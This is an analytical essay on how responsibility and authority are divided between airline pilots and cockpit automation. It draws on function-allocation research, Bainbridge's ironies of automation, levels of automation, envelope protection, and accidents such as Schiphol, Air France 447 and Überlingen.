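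According to *Requirements for effective function allocation* (2014), designers who divide work among humans usually consider both who will do a job and who will answer for it, but when they divide work between humans and machines, they often ask only whether the machine can do the job. The human then remains responsible for the results of someone else's software, which the researcher David Woods called the "responsibility-authority double-bind" in 1985. If the human cannot judge whether the software is right, they must decide whether to trust it without good grounds for either choice.

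Pritchett's principle describes the law, which a legislature could change. People can sometimes pass responsibility to one another. A captain who rests on a long flight hands over to another qualified pilot, who takes on real duties, although the captain remains in command. Present automation cannot take on duties in this way, which makes the principle hard to avoid. Pritchett herself objects to the present arrangement because most automation cannot detect its own limits and request help, so the responsible human has to wait for a rare failure and catch it in time, which people do badly.

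### What a person needs in order to answer fairly

Since Aristotle, philosophers have generally tied responsibility to knowing what one is doing and having control over it. In a cockpit, control depends on working switches, time and skill, so it helps to consider these three and knowledge separately. The Turkish Airlines accident at Schiphol illustrates all four.

- Knowledge of what is happening. The crew could see which mode the autothrottle was in, but had no way to learn which altimeter it was using.
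- Power to change it. The autothrottle undid the first officer's correction, so the crew had full power over thrust only once they disconnected it.
- Time to act. The crew had 24 seconds between the speed falling below the selected value and the stall warning.
- Competence. Recovering from a stall at 460 feet takes practised skill, and a pilot who has rarely trained for it may know what to do and still do it too slowly.

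If one of these is missing through no fault of the pilot, it is unfair to blame the pilot for the result, but the case is different if the pilot gave it up. The Schiphol captain continued his approach past 1,000 feet when the airline's rules required him to abandon it, which used up height and time he later needed. He can fairly be held responsible for that choice, even though he could not have known how the autothrottle used the altimeters.

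The conditions can also be partly met. A pilot may have only ten seconds to act, or only a vague understanding of a mode. Section 91.3 makes the pilot in command responsible in every case, so whoever later judges the pilot's conduct has to decide whether that is fair.

### Billings's reasons for keeping the pilot in command

In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), Charles Billings, a scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center, bases a design philosophy on the pilot's legal position. He reasons that because the pilot bears the ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight, the human must be in command. His other principles follow from that one. To command, pilots have to be involved, and to be involved they have to be informed. They must be able to monitor the automation, so it has to behave predictably. The automation should monitor the pilots too, and each must have information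 about the other's intended actions.

He also lists attributes that aircraft automation should have, beginning with accountability and subordination. Automation is accountable if the pilot can find out what it is doing and why, and subordinate if it stays under the pilot's command.

Billings drew his evidence partly from the accident record. Accidents in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground fell sharply after airliners began to carry ground proximity warning systems in 1975. These systems alert the pilots and leave the escape manoeuvre to them. But Billings also found accidents that involved the automation. Before a Northwest MD-82 crashed at Detroit and a Delta 727 crashed at Dallas, the crews had apparently not checked that the aircraft was set up for takeoff, and the automatic warning that should have alerted them did not work. In other cases, including an Indian Airlines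 A320 at Bangalore, the automation did what its designers intended, but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances.

Accident rates in United States air transport had stayed level or fallen during ten years of highly automated two-pilot aircraft, and he did not conclude that automation had made flying more dangerous. He and the airlines' trade association complained that designers had no consistent philosophy for deciding what to automate.

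Billings also wanted people in command because they can pick out a faint signal from noise, reason under uncertainty and cope with failures that no designer foresaw. Computers have become better at picking out faint signals since 1991, but unforeseen failures remain the stronger argument. According to Pritchett's 2026 figures, technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20 per cent of normal commercial flights, and crews usually deal with them routinely. Just over half of accidents involved a technical failure that the pilots could not resolve. Anyone who wants to remove the pilot needs another way to handle malfunctions, though these figures do not show that a machine would have done worse.

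Under current law the pilot is responsible for the flight, so the pilot must be in command, because it would be unfair to make people answer for what they may not control. This argument is not a reason to keep the law. If a government made manufacturers responsible for certain flights, then by the same reasoning the manufacturers should have command. The case for a human in command would then have to rest on how well humans perform.

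### Counting the mismatches

*Measuring human-automation function allocation* (Pritchett, Kim and Feigh, 2014) presents eight groups of measures for judging how work in a cockpit is divided between humans and automation. With one group, designers can count mismatches between responsibility and authority. Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a Georgia Institute of Technology report to NASA, covers the same eight groups in detail.

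The analyst first breaks the flight into functions, such as controlling airspeed, and each function into actions. The analyst then labels each action with the agent that executes it and the agent responsible for its outcome. If the two agents differ, there is a mismatch. The static measure is the number of functions that the automation performs while the pilot remains responsible.

A mismatch also creates work, because the responsible agent has to check what the other agent is doing. The dynamic measure therefore includes the number and duration of these extra actions during a simulated flight. For example, if the flight management system follows the waypoints, the pilot has to confirm the active waypoint and monitor the distance to it. A pilot who steered the same route manually would have no separate supervising to do.

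Johnson applied this to a computer model of a descent into Los Angeles, with four ways of sharing the work.

| Arrangement | Functions the automation performs and the pilot answers for | Static count |
|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | Vertical profile, waypoints, communication with air traffic control | 3 |
| Mostly automated | Vertical profile, waypoints | 2 |
| Mixed | Waypoints | 1 |
| Mostly manual | None | 0 |

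The count of zero mismatches depends on an assumption about heading, airspeed and vertical speed, which the automation also controls in all four arrangements. Johnson treats the automation as responsible for these three functions because regulators have certified it for them. Section 91.3 makes no exception for certified equipment. If the analyst follows the law and makes the pilot responsible for those functions too, the counts become 6, 5, 4 and 3. The ranking stays the same, but every arrangement then has mismatches.

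In the simulated flights, the more automated arrangements required more of the extra monitoring. The simulated pilots stopped doing it when they reached their limit on simultaneous tasks, or when they were in an "opportunistic" state, reacting to whatever stood out. This result should be read with care because it doesn't come from observing real pilots, and the modellers had given monitoring a low priority and specified which checks belonged to each state. The model does show that a pilot can remain responsible throughout a busy descent while no longer making the checks needed to meet that responsibility.

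### An example with four functions

Counting mismatches gives each one equal weight, so a designer also needs to know how well the responsible person could step in. Suppose a jet is descending at 240 knots and 2,000 feet a minute. High ground lies eight nautical miles to one side of the route, and another aircraft is flying 1,000 feet below the altitude at which the jet should level off. The automation receives altitude clearances by data link and loads them itself. The times for the first two functions follow from these speeds and distances, and the time for thrust comes from the Schiphol accident.

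| Function | Who acts | Who answers | What that person can see | Time to step in | Mismatch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the route | Flight management system | Pilot in command | Route, next waypoint and own position on a map | About 2 minutes from a wrong turn to high ground | Yes, manageable |
| Levelling off at the cleared altitude | Data link and autopilot | Pilot in command | The message and the loaded altitude, if the pilot compares them | 30 seconds from the correct altitude to the other aircraft's | Yes, tight |
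| Setting thrust on the approach | Autothrottle | Pilot in command | Lever position, mode and speed, but not which altimeter the autothrottle uses | 24 seconds from low speed to stall warning | Yes, unfair |
| Extending the flaps | Pilot | Pilot in command | Lever and flap indicator | The crew chooses the moment | No, if the captain is flying |

Each mismatch needs a different remedy. For the route, a clear map and a habit of checking each turn may be enough. For the altitude, the designer can require a pilot to accept the new value before the autopilot uses it, which returns the decision to the person who answers for it. For the thrust, no display shows the source of the height reading, so more vigilance would not solve the problem. The designer has to display the source, make the autothrottle compare both altimeters, or stop expecting the pilot to catch this fault.

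The thrust row also shows the weakness of treating certified automation as responsible. Johnson's convention makes the automation responsible for airspeed control, so the function that failed at Schiphol would not count as a mismatch between responsibility and authority.

If the first officer extends the flaps, that row shows a mismatch between two people. Crews manage this mismatch with spoken commands and cross-checks, and the captain can ask the first officer what they are doing.

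### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

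One of Elish's cases is Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on the pilots' fatal errors and gave less attention to the automation, which had left the crew with little practice at hand-flying and then returned control to them in a confusing situation.

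Her argument rests on a close reading of a few cases, so it shows how an operator can end up with the blame, but not how often this happens. Sometimes the manufacturer takes responsibility instead. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died in the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crash and agreed not to blame the pilots.

If this idea were applied, investigators, employers and courts would first establish whether the pilot had knowledge, power, time and competence, and only then decide how much blame was fair. The manufacturer could also complete a table like the one above and give it to the regulator before the aircraft enters service. Nobody could then claim after an accident that the pilot had been expected to catch a fault that no display revealed.

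### Human oversight in name only

More cynically, a company could keep a human in the system mainly so that it can say one is there. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) accuse organisations of this when they use the phrase "human in the loop" to reassure people about AI decision systems. They draw on the researcher Ben Green, who argues that policies requiring human oversight allow government agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. Organisations can also benefit legally from adding a person. Some European data protection rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so human involvement may remove those rights.

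Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than a hundred studies, in which human-AI combinations performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks. When the AI was better than the human, adding the human tended to make the result worse.

Most of this evidence comes from outside aviation. The cockpit differs in that a human can watch the machine's sensors and change its commands. Wilson and colleagues accept that the phrase has a real meaning in this kind of supervisory control, and their complaint concerns decision systems that lack such a connection. But even with that connection, an operator may look too rarely to intervene in time. Suppose one operator on the ground supervises 12 aircraft and looks at each for 15 seconds in turn. Each aircraft then goes unwatched for 165 seconds at a time, which is longer than the roughly 100 seconds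 from idle thrust to stall warning at Schiphol.

An assessor who applied this objection would stop accepting a human's presence as evidence of safety. The applicant would have to state what the person can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening changes the result, and demonstrate this with realistic numbers of aircraft and failures. If the person has no measurable effect, the applicant should leave them out of the safety case and the law should not hold them responsible.

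### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they could have predicted and controlled what it would do. If a machine learns from experience, its makers may be unable to predict its behaviour even in principle, and its operator cannot predict it either. Matthias concluded that in such cases nobody can fairly be held responsible, and that society must either stop using these machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

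Such a gap in responsibility is less likely with rule-based automation. Somebody at the manufacturer decided that retard flare would accept a height marked as valid, and somebody reviewed that decision after the reports of 2003. With a large learned system, an investigator may find no single choice that produced the fatal command.

A company that knowingly puts an unpredictable controller on an airliner can answer for that decision, even if nobody could have predicted the controller's particular action. The law already treats some dangerous activities this way. People who blast rock or keep wild animals may have to pay for the harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. This settles liability, but it may leave nobody morally responsible if everyone involved acted carefully and the risk was worth taking.

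The objection is a reason to assign responsibility before the flight. A named organisation would accept the risk of unpredicted behaviour as a condition of approval, record enough data to reconstruct each decision, and limit what the learned system can command. Naming the pilot in command as responsible in the approval documents would fill the responsibility gap only formally, because it would give the pilot a duty that nobody could perform.

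### Making manufacturers and airlines answer

If pilots cannot fairly answer for some functions, the companies that automate those functions could answer for them instead. Britain has chosen this approach for cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company is responsible for each authorised self-driving system, and the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives while the system is in control. The driver becomes responsible again after the car has signalled them to take over and they have had time to do so.

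An aviation version would state when the manufacturer answers for a function. For the autothrottle, this might be during a normal approach with both altimeters working. Under those conditions, the pilot would no longer have to check the thrust for hidden faults, and the manufacturer would have a strong financial reason to make the autothrottle compare the two altimeters. The airline would answer for maintenance, training and the decision to use the function.

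The difficulty arises when the conditions for the manufacturer's responsibility are no longer met. Manufacturers would want to define those conditions narrowly, and a failed altimeter might end their responsibility just when the pilot most needed help. Unlike a car, which can often stop and wait for its driver, an aircraft has to keep flying, so the rule would need a minimum handover time. The manufacturer would have to remain responsible until the pilot had received a clear warning and had that much time to take over. Pilots would also have less reason to practise a task for which someone else answers, even though they might have to resume it in the worst conditions.

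For some functions, only the companies that built and maintain the system can sensibly be held responsible for how it flies. An emergency landing system, like the Autoland that landed a small aircraft in Colorado in December 2025, exists partly for flights on which the only pilot is unconscious. That pilot would not know what the system was doing and would have no power or time to correct it.

For ordinary airline flights, sharing responsibility seems better than transferring it completely. The pilot in command should keep the duty to ensure that the flight ends safely, because someone has to decide what to do when several functions fail together. Manufacturers and airlines should be responsible for the functions whose faults the pilot can't reasonably be expected to catch.

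### Whether the machine could be responsible

People often call a machine responsible when they mean only that it caused something, as in "the autothrottle was responsible for the loss of thrust". That use is uncontroversial, but it doesn't imply a duty or identify anyone who must answer for the result.

Existing aviation law does not allow a machine to hold the duty. Even for an aircraft with nobody on board, ICAO defines the remote pilot as a person to whom the operator has assigned essential duties. A legislature could still create a new kind of legal person, as it did with companies. In 2017 the European Parliament proposed considering a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots, but the European Union has not adopted it. Such a person could pay damages only from money or insurance that somebody else supplied. Unless the law prevented it, the people who made the real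 decisions could also use the status to shift liability onto a machine that had no money.

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set a higher standard in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They require that an agent's behaviour respond to reasons, and that the agent take responsibility for it, partly by accepting that others may fairly praise or blame the agent. A machine that noticed when following an instruction would defeat the instruction's purpose might meet the first requirement for a narrow task, but present automation does not meet the second. *Requirements for effective function allocation* says that automation, unlike human team members, has no sense of responsibility, does not worry about consequences and feels no shame.

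The law holds companies responsible even though a company, like a machine, feels no shame. Unlike today's machines, however, a company has assets to lose and people who can understand an accusation, explain a decision and change how the company behaves. A future machine might acquire some equivalent of these, and the philosophers' conditions don't require a human body. For an aircraft entering service now, every entry in the "who answers" column needs to name a person or an organisation.

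## Dividing the work between crew and automation

Responsibility for a function is easier to assign once designers have decided whether the crew or the automation performs it. Designers have made that choice by comparing what people and machines do best, by automating as much as the technology allows, or by first asking why a person is aboard. Schutte, Goodrich and Williams describe all three approaches in *Synergistic Allocation of Flight Expertise on the Flight Deck (SAFEdeck)* and argue for the third, which they call "complemation".

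### Comparing abilities

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control for the National Research Council. It listed what people did better than the machines of the day, and what the machines did better.

| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly to control signals |
| Recognising patterns | Applying force smoothly and precisely |
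| Improvising | Repeating routine tasks |
| Storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Reasoning from particular cases to general rules | Reasoning from rules to particular cases, including calculation |
| Exercising judgement | Doing many different things at once |

To apply Fitts's list, the designer breaks the flight into tasks and assigns each one to the crew or the automation, whichever does it better. For example, the autothrottle holds a descent speed to within two knots, and the captain decides whether a storm justifies a detour. The designer must give a reason for every choice, and can often check that reason in simulator tests. Engineers still think this way. In a National Academies discussion of unmanned aircraft, automation gets the detailed, repetitive work because people get worse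 at it over time, and people get the unusual and complex problems.

Lists of what people and machines each do better date quickly. Computers can now store more information than any pilot and detect fainter signals. If the better performer always gets the task, the pilot's share shrinks with each generation of equipment, and nobody checks whether the remaining tasks make up a job that a person can do well.

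The method also treats tasks as separate. A pilot flying by hand may feel the aircraft handling differently as ice builds up on the wings. An autopilot holds altitude more accurately, but the pilot loses that clue when using it. Nehemiah Jordan objected in 1963 that people and machines are complementary, so designers should stop comparing them and work out how to combine them. Kaliardos adds that no list can capture all the trade-offs, or the almost endless ways people and automation can work together.

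Monitoring is the clearest example of the problem. According to Aerospace America, Pritchett's point that people monitor badly draws on a 1951 National Research Council report. This is very probably the report Fitts edited. A designer who accepted the point would assign monitoring to a machine, but in practice, when automation flies the aircraft, the pilot usually ends up monitoring it.

### Automating as much as possible

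Designers have both financial and safety reasons to automate more. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, cite an analysis of a large US airline in which a 3 per cent saving in fuel could raise profits by 23 per cent. Automation can help achieve such savings. Wiener and Curry also note that investigators attribute more than half of accidents to human error, which tempts engineers to remove the human. But one Boeing 767 pilot complained to the Los Angeles Times (1985) that the aircraft's designers had "automated everything".

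Under this method, the crew gets whatever the engineers could not automate. Schutte and colleagues point out that these leftover tasks are usually very difficult and may be largely unrelated. A pilot might have to type in a route, watch displays for six hours and then recover from a stall at night.

Automation can also cause the error it was meant to prevent. Some twin-propeller aircraft have an autofeather system, which senses a loss of engine power after takeoff and turns that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the airflow to reduce drag. It is meant to keep a hurried pilot from shutting down the wrong engine. Wiener and Curry describe a Swift Aire Nord 262 on which a broken hydraulic hose triggered the system just after takeoff from Los Angeles. The system feathered the right propeller, although that engine had lost no power. The crew then shut down the left engine, and people died when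 the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the main argument against automating as much as possible in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave that same operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator also has to cope with the designers' mistakes.

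The crew usually still has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, so an expert pilot who has only monitored for several years may have no more skill than a beginner when the autopilot disconnects. That pilot will probably need more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

To take over from the automation, a pilot also has to understand how the aircraft is behaving. People learn how a system behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and monitoring gives them less of that experience. A pilot who has been flying remembers the last few corrections and already has the next one in mind, while one who has been monitoring must first work out what the aircraft is doing and what correction it needs, perhaps in seconds.

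Monitoring the automation is also hard, because laboratory studies have found that even motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. If a company installed the computer because it decides faster or considers more variables than a person can, the operator can't check each decision and can judge only whether the overall result looks acceptable.

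People practise manual control less often as automation becomes more reliable, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also warned that the first operators of an automated plant had learned their skills by controlling it manually, but their successors would never have had that experience.

Wiener and Curry had already seen signs of this in airlines. One training manager wrote to them that good first officers who had spent only eight or nine months on the highly automated Lockheed L-1011 had become inactive or complacent by the time they returned to the older Boeing 707 for command training. The airline doubled their en-route training time. A single letter is weak evidence, and Wiener and Curry knew of no accident for which investigators had cited lost flying skill.

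Even if Bainbridge is right, automation could make flying safer overall, because its benefits on thousands of ordinary flights may outweigh the harm on a few difficult ones. Her argument would also no longer apply if automation could handle every failure itself, since nobody would need to take over. Until someone demonstrates that it can, a designer who automates nearly everything still relies on the crew as a backup, while making them less able to take over.

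### Starting from the reason a human is aboard

Complemation starts with the question of why the aircraft needs a human. Schutte and colleagues see the pilot's main role as making high-level decisions, dealing with emergencies and unforeseen situations, and backing up the automation. The designer then works out what the pilot needs for that role, such as practised manual flying skills and up-to-date knowledge of where the aircraft is and what it is doing. The pilot keeps the tasks that provide this practice and knowledge, even if a machine could do parts of them better. Automation compensates for human weaknesses where they would cause trouble.

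An autopilot, for example, levels off at an assigned altitude more precisely than a pilot does, but doing it by hand keeps the pilot involved and in practice. People are known to forget to do things at a set moment, so under complemation the pilot levels off while the automation gives a reminder as the aircraft nears the altitude and a stronger alert if the pilot does nothing.

This method works only if its answer to the opening question is right. If well-practised crews handled emergencies badly, the designer would have given up precision without any benefit. The method also has no formula for how much flying is enough. Every task the designer gives back to the pilot adds workload, so the designer may have to reconsider tasks assigned earlier.

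### Levels of automation

Having chosen a method, a designer still has to say how far the automation should go within each task. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, in a study of undersea vehicles that people control from a distance. In simplified wording, it has ten levels:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
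4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts and informs the person only if its program calls for that.
10. It decides and acts regardless of the person.

The scale shows small differences that matter in a cockpit. Suppose the automation proposes a turn towards another airport while both pilots are busy with a fire checklist. At level 5 the aircraft continues straight ahead until somebody answers, while at level 6 it turns even if nobody does.

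Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens extended the idea in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divided each function into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and each of these four stages can have its own level of automation. A diversion aid might collect weather reports and rank the airports automatically, leave the choice to the captain, and then fly the route. They advised caution about highly automating the choice of action when a wrong decision could have serious consequences.

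Billings described much the same range in terms of the pilot's role, calling it a "control-management continuum". It starts with direct manual control, followed by assisted and shared control. Next come three kinds of management, and the last stage is autonomous operation. In management by delegation, the pilot gives the automation a task such as holding a heading. In management by consent, the automation waits for the pilot's approval before it acts, and in management by exception it acts unless the pilot objects. A crew can move along the continuum during a flight, for example by taking back manual control for the landing.

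Kaliardos objects that levels of automation hide the functions that matter. His example is the six-level scale for cars published by the standards body SAE. Driving involves three tasks: steering, controlling speed and responding to hazards. Each task has a normal mode and a fallback mode for failures, which makes six combinations. Each combination may or may not include judging whether conditions are suitable, which makes 12, and separating decisions from actions makes 24. Six levels cannot describe all 24, even before considering whether a person or a machine handles each one.

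Aircraft have many more functions, and when the FAA approves a design, its specialists may examine hundreds of them without using levels of automation. Some airlines based cockpit policies on levels, and many had to revise them because crews did not use the automation that way. Kaliardos is also concerned that an advisory committee on drones appeared to recommend tying pilot qualifications and equipment to such levels. A drone could then satisfy the rule for its level without anyone examining the details that determine its safety.

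Matthew Johnson, a robotics researcher, and his colleagues make a similar criticism of levels of automation in their work on "coactive design", which starts from how people and machines depend on each other. Two functions at the same level can place different demands on a person, and a higher level is not necessarily better. Jamieson and Skraaning go further and question whether the levels predict human performance well enough to guide design. The FAA's 2025 framework distinguishes automation by type of task, such as controlling the aircraft or presenting information, and the FAA expects the approval criteria to differ between types.

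Levels of automation still work as shorthand for one stage of one function. "Level 6 for choosing a diversion airport" is a reasonable start to a specification, provided the designer adds what the pilot will see and how long the pilot has to veto the choice.

### The pilot flies and the automation watches

Most discussion of levels of automation assumes that the human supervises. Pritchett said at the US government's Volpe Center that her field had often accepted the overall architecture and then quibbled over the interface, training and procedures. Chambers and Nagel had raised the larger question of whether the automation should assist the pilot or the pilot should assist the automation in *Pilots of the future* (1985).

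Wiener and Curry supplied much of the reasoning for returning the human to the loop. They pointed out that designers can automate control and monitoring independently. An airliner on autopilot has automatic control and a human monitor, but a designer could instead have a person fly and a computer monitor. They asked whether someone who is flying detects failures better than someone who is watching, and whether a passive monitor needs time to warm up before taking control. One reason to automate the monitoring is that pilots tend to do one thing at a time. During a difficult turn onto a track, they may neglect their airspeed, which a computer can check continuously.

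SAFEdeck, the flight deck that Schutte and colleagues designed, goes part of the way towards this reversal. The pilot commands the aircraft only through the stick and throttle, and dialling in an altitude just sets a target to fly to. To join an airway, the pilot flies to it, selects it and pulls a trigger. The automation then follows the airway and, near its end, reminds the pilot to disconnect the automation, fly the next turn and engage it again. If the pilot does nothing, the automation makes the planned turn and sounds a warning that deliberately takes effort to silence, so that pilots don't get used to leaving the turn to the machine.

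The designers tested a simplified version of SAFEdeck in a simulator with 24 experienced pilots who were not qualified to fly by instruments alone. Each pilot flew four flights of about an hour while doing additional tasks. The study compared SAFEdeck with manual flying and with automation like that of a modern airliner. When the automation failed, pilots noticed sooner with SAFEdeck than with full automation. They also reported less mental demand and effort than in manual flying, and preferred SAFEdeck to both alternatives. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant.

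The earlier detection is the most important result because it supports the idea that people notice failures sooner if they take part in the flying. But the pilots were not airline crews, the airspace was fictitious, and the simulator reproduced only part of the job. The experiment is a good reason to test the idea on airline crews before redesigning an airliner around it.

A team at the University of Illinois, working with NASA, reversed the roles more completely. *Engineering Safety Critical Cyber Physical Human Systems*, a presentation from the project, takes the view that there is no good practical way to hand control back to a person in time. The Illinois design avoids this handoff by having the pilot fly from the start. *Inverting the Human/Automation Equation to Support Situation Awareness* (Kirlik, Ackerman and colleagues, 2015) describes automation that "looks over the shoulder" of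 the pilot and steps in to prevent a loss of control.

The system compares the aircraft's state with five safety envelopes, each of which relates two quantities, such as angle of attack and sideslip. Every envelope has a soft limit that serves as a warning and a hard limit that the system enforces. A display beside the main flight instruments shows a box containing the control inputs that are currently safe. A blue marker shows where the pilot is holding the controls, and a green marker shows the nearest safe position. While the pilot stays inside the box, the markers coincide and the pilot has complete control. If the pilot pulls too far, the blue marker leaves the box and the aircraft follows the green marker, which stays inside.

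The team added the display because pilots in earlier trials did not realise that the system was correcting their inputs, and they felt hindered even though it kept the aircraft stable. A system that intervenes can therefore confuse a pilot much as an autopilot can.

Kirlik and colleagues planned to have pilots fly ten two-minute wind-shear scenarios in each of three configurations: a standard display, the new display alone, and the new display with active protection. They expected active protection to do best, but their paper gives no results. Seefeldt (2015) followed with an initial pilot study at the same laboratory, described in *Designing and evaluating an automation display*. An initial display study cannot show whether the reversed arrangement would prevent accidents in airline service.

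Machine monitors also have weaknesses, since they can give false alarms and crews can ignore valid ones. Wiener and Curry describe a takeoff from Denver in which a false stall warning shook the control column of a Texas International DC-9 at about 150 knots. The airspeed and pitch looked normal, but the crew abandoned the takeoff, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. In another case, a captain continued an approach through three valid ground proximity alerts, crossed the start of the runway 61 knots too fast and overran the far end.

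Pilots would also tire if they flew by hand for ten hours, so full reversal is more plausible for short phases such as takeoff and approach. SAFEdeck's compromise suits long flights because the automation holds each leg. To catch a pilot who flies perfectly to the wrong airport, the automation in either arrangement would need some information about what the pilot is trying to do. A DLR cockpit reported by AOPA, the US pilots' association, estimates the pilots' intentions, awareness and stress from their eye movements, gestures and control actions. It can then make suggestions, but it has the same difficulties inferring goals as the earlier cockpit assistants.

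### One diversion, divided three ways

Suppose an airliner with two pilots loses a hydraulic system in cruise, and its flaps will extend only partway. It has to approach at 170 knots instead of 140. Stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed, and (170 ÷ 140)² is about 1.47, so a landing run of 1,500 metres becomes about 2,200 metres before any safety margin. Airport A is 15 minutes away and has a 2,000-metre runway. Airport B is 35 minutes away and has a 3,000-metre runway.

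| Task | Comparing abilities | Automating as much as possible | Complemation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the failure | Automation detects it, crew diagnoses it | Automation | Automation detects it, crew confirms the diagnosis |
| Calculate the landing distance | Automation | Automation | Automation |
| Choose the airport | Crew | Automation | Crew, from options the automation has checked |
| Turn and start the descent | Automation | Automation | Crew, with reminders |
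| Hold the new route | Automation | Automation | Automation |
| Land with partial flaps | Crew | Automation if approved for this, otherwise crew | Crew, while the automation calls out deviations |
| Deal with anything unforeseen | Crew | Crew | Crew |

Twenty minutes into the diversion, a controller tells the crew by radio that a disabled aircraft has blocked the runway at B.

If the designer divided the work by comparing the abilities of crew and automation, the captain chose airport B and probably remembers that the runway at A was too short, which helps with finding a third airport. But the crew has not flown the aircraft since the failure and will have to land it by hand, faster than usual. This division may also not last, because the same method would give the choice of airport to the automation once software ranks airports better than captains do.

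With as much automation as possible, the system may select a third airport in seconds and do better than either of the other arrangements, provided that its designers foresaw a blocked runway and someone enters the controller's message. Otherwise the crew has to find out why the automation chose B and what was wrong with A, then select a new airport and perhaps fly the approach by hand. This is an example of Bainbridge's problem, because the crew must make the hardest decision after taking the least part in the diversion.

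Under complemation, the crew has already compared the airports and felt how the aircraft handles in the turn. Complemation also produces the fewest mismatches between responsibility and authority. Its drawback is the workload just after the failure, when one pilot has to fly while the other works through the checklist. A pilot alone might not manage both.

A mixture probably suits this flight best. The crew would normally choose the airport and fly the turn, but could hand the turn to the automation if they had to deal with smoke or a second failure. The designer can test this by simulating the blocked runway for crews under each arrangement and measuring how long they take to choose a suitable third airport and how well they land there.

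## Deciding when the machine may override the crew

Even when a designer divides the work carefully, the crew and the automation will sometimes issue opposing commands, so someone must decide in advance which command prevails. Levels of automation do not specify when a machine should be able to override the crew. Aviation has decades of experience with machines that can, and the results range from saving unconscious pilots to the two 737 MAX crashes.

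### Hard and soft limits

On an Airbus A320 in normal operation, a pilot who pulls the sidestick fully back gets the highest angle of attack the computers allow. The same computers limit the bank to 67 degrees and, with the flaps up, the load to 2.5 g, or two and a half times the aircraft's weight. On the Boeing 777, by contrast, the control wheel resists when the bank passes about 35 degrees, but a pilot who pushes harder can keep rolling.

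The case for hard limits is that a pilot with a mountain ahead can pull the stick back as far as it will go without having to judge how close the aircraft is to stalling. When US Airways 1549 lost thrust in both engines over New York in 2009, the captain could hold the stick back in the last seconds before landing on the Hudson River without stalling the aircraft. The argument for soft limits is that a pilot in an unforeseen emergency may have good reason to exceed them, even if doing so damages the aircraft, to prevent a crash.

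*Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes a Boeing 747 that lost an engine at 41,000 feet in 1985. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and dived, and he regained control at 9,500 feet. The recovery reached about 5 g, twice the Airbus limit of 2.5 g. It bent the wings and tore off parts of the tail, but everyone survived. A recovery limited to 2.5 g would have used more than twice the height. But a bank limit might have prevented the dive, so the case can be cited both for and against limits that pilots cannot override.

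Accident rates do not settle the argument, because Airbus and Boeing aircraft differ in many other ways. Hard limits depend more on good sensing, since a pilot cannot override a limit that the computers have set incorrectly. The computers on Airbus aircraft therefore remove some protections when the sensors disagree. Air France 447 had lost its stall protection this way before its crew stalled it.

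### Collision advisories and Überlingen

A collision avoidance system can give pilots instructions that conflict with those of a controller on the ground. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. If another aircraft is on course to come too close, TCAS issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. According to Inagaki, the advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and pilots should respond within five seconds.

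TCAS does not move the controls, and the pilot may disregard an advisory that is certainly wrong. But disregarding one is dangerous, because the other crew is relying on the pilot to follow it. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, and one is told to climb and the other to descend, each at 1,500 feet a minute. If both comply, they are 1,250 feet apart after 25 seconds, ignoring the time they take to start moving. If the crew told to climb descends at that rate instead, the aircraft are still at the same height.

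On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, handling the traffic alone, noticed the conflict late. About 43 seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the aircraft's collision avoidance systems issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing crew descended. The Tupolev crew kept descending after the controller repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people aboard died.

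The controller's plan would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, but its crew followed TCAS while the other crew followed the controller. TCAS would have prevented the collision if both crews had followed its advisories. The controller had no display of the advisories, and the rules of the time were contradictory about which instruction a pilot should follow. In 2003 ICAO made explicit that pilots are to follow the advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

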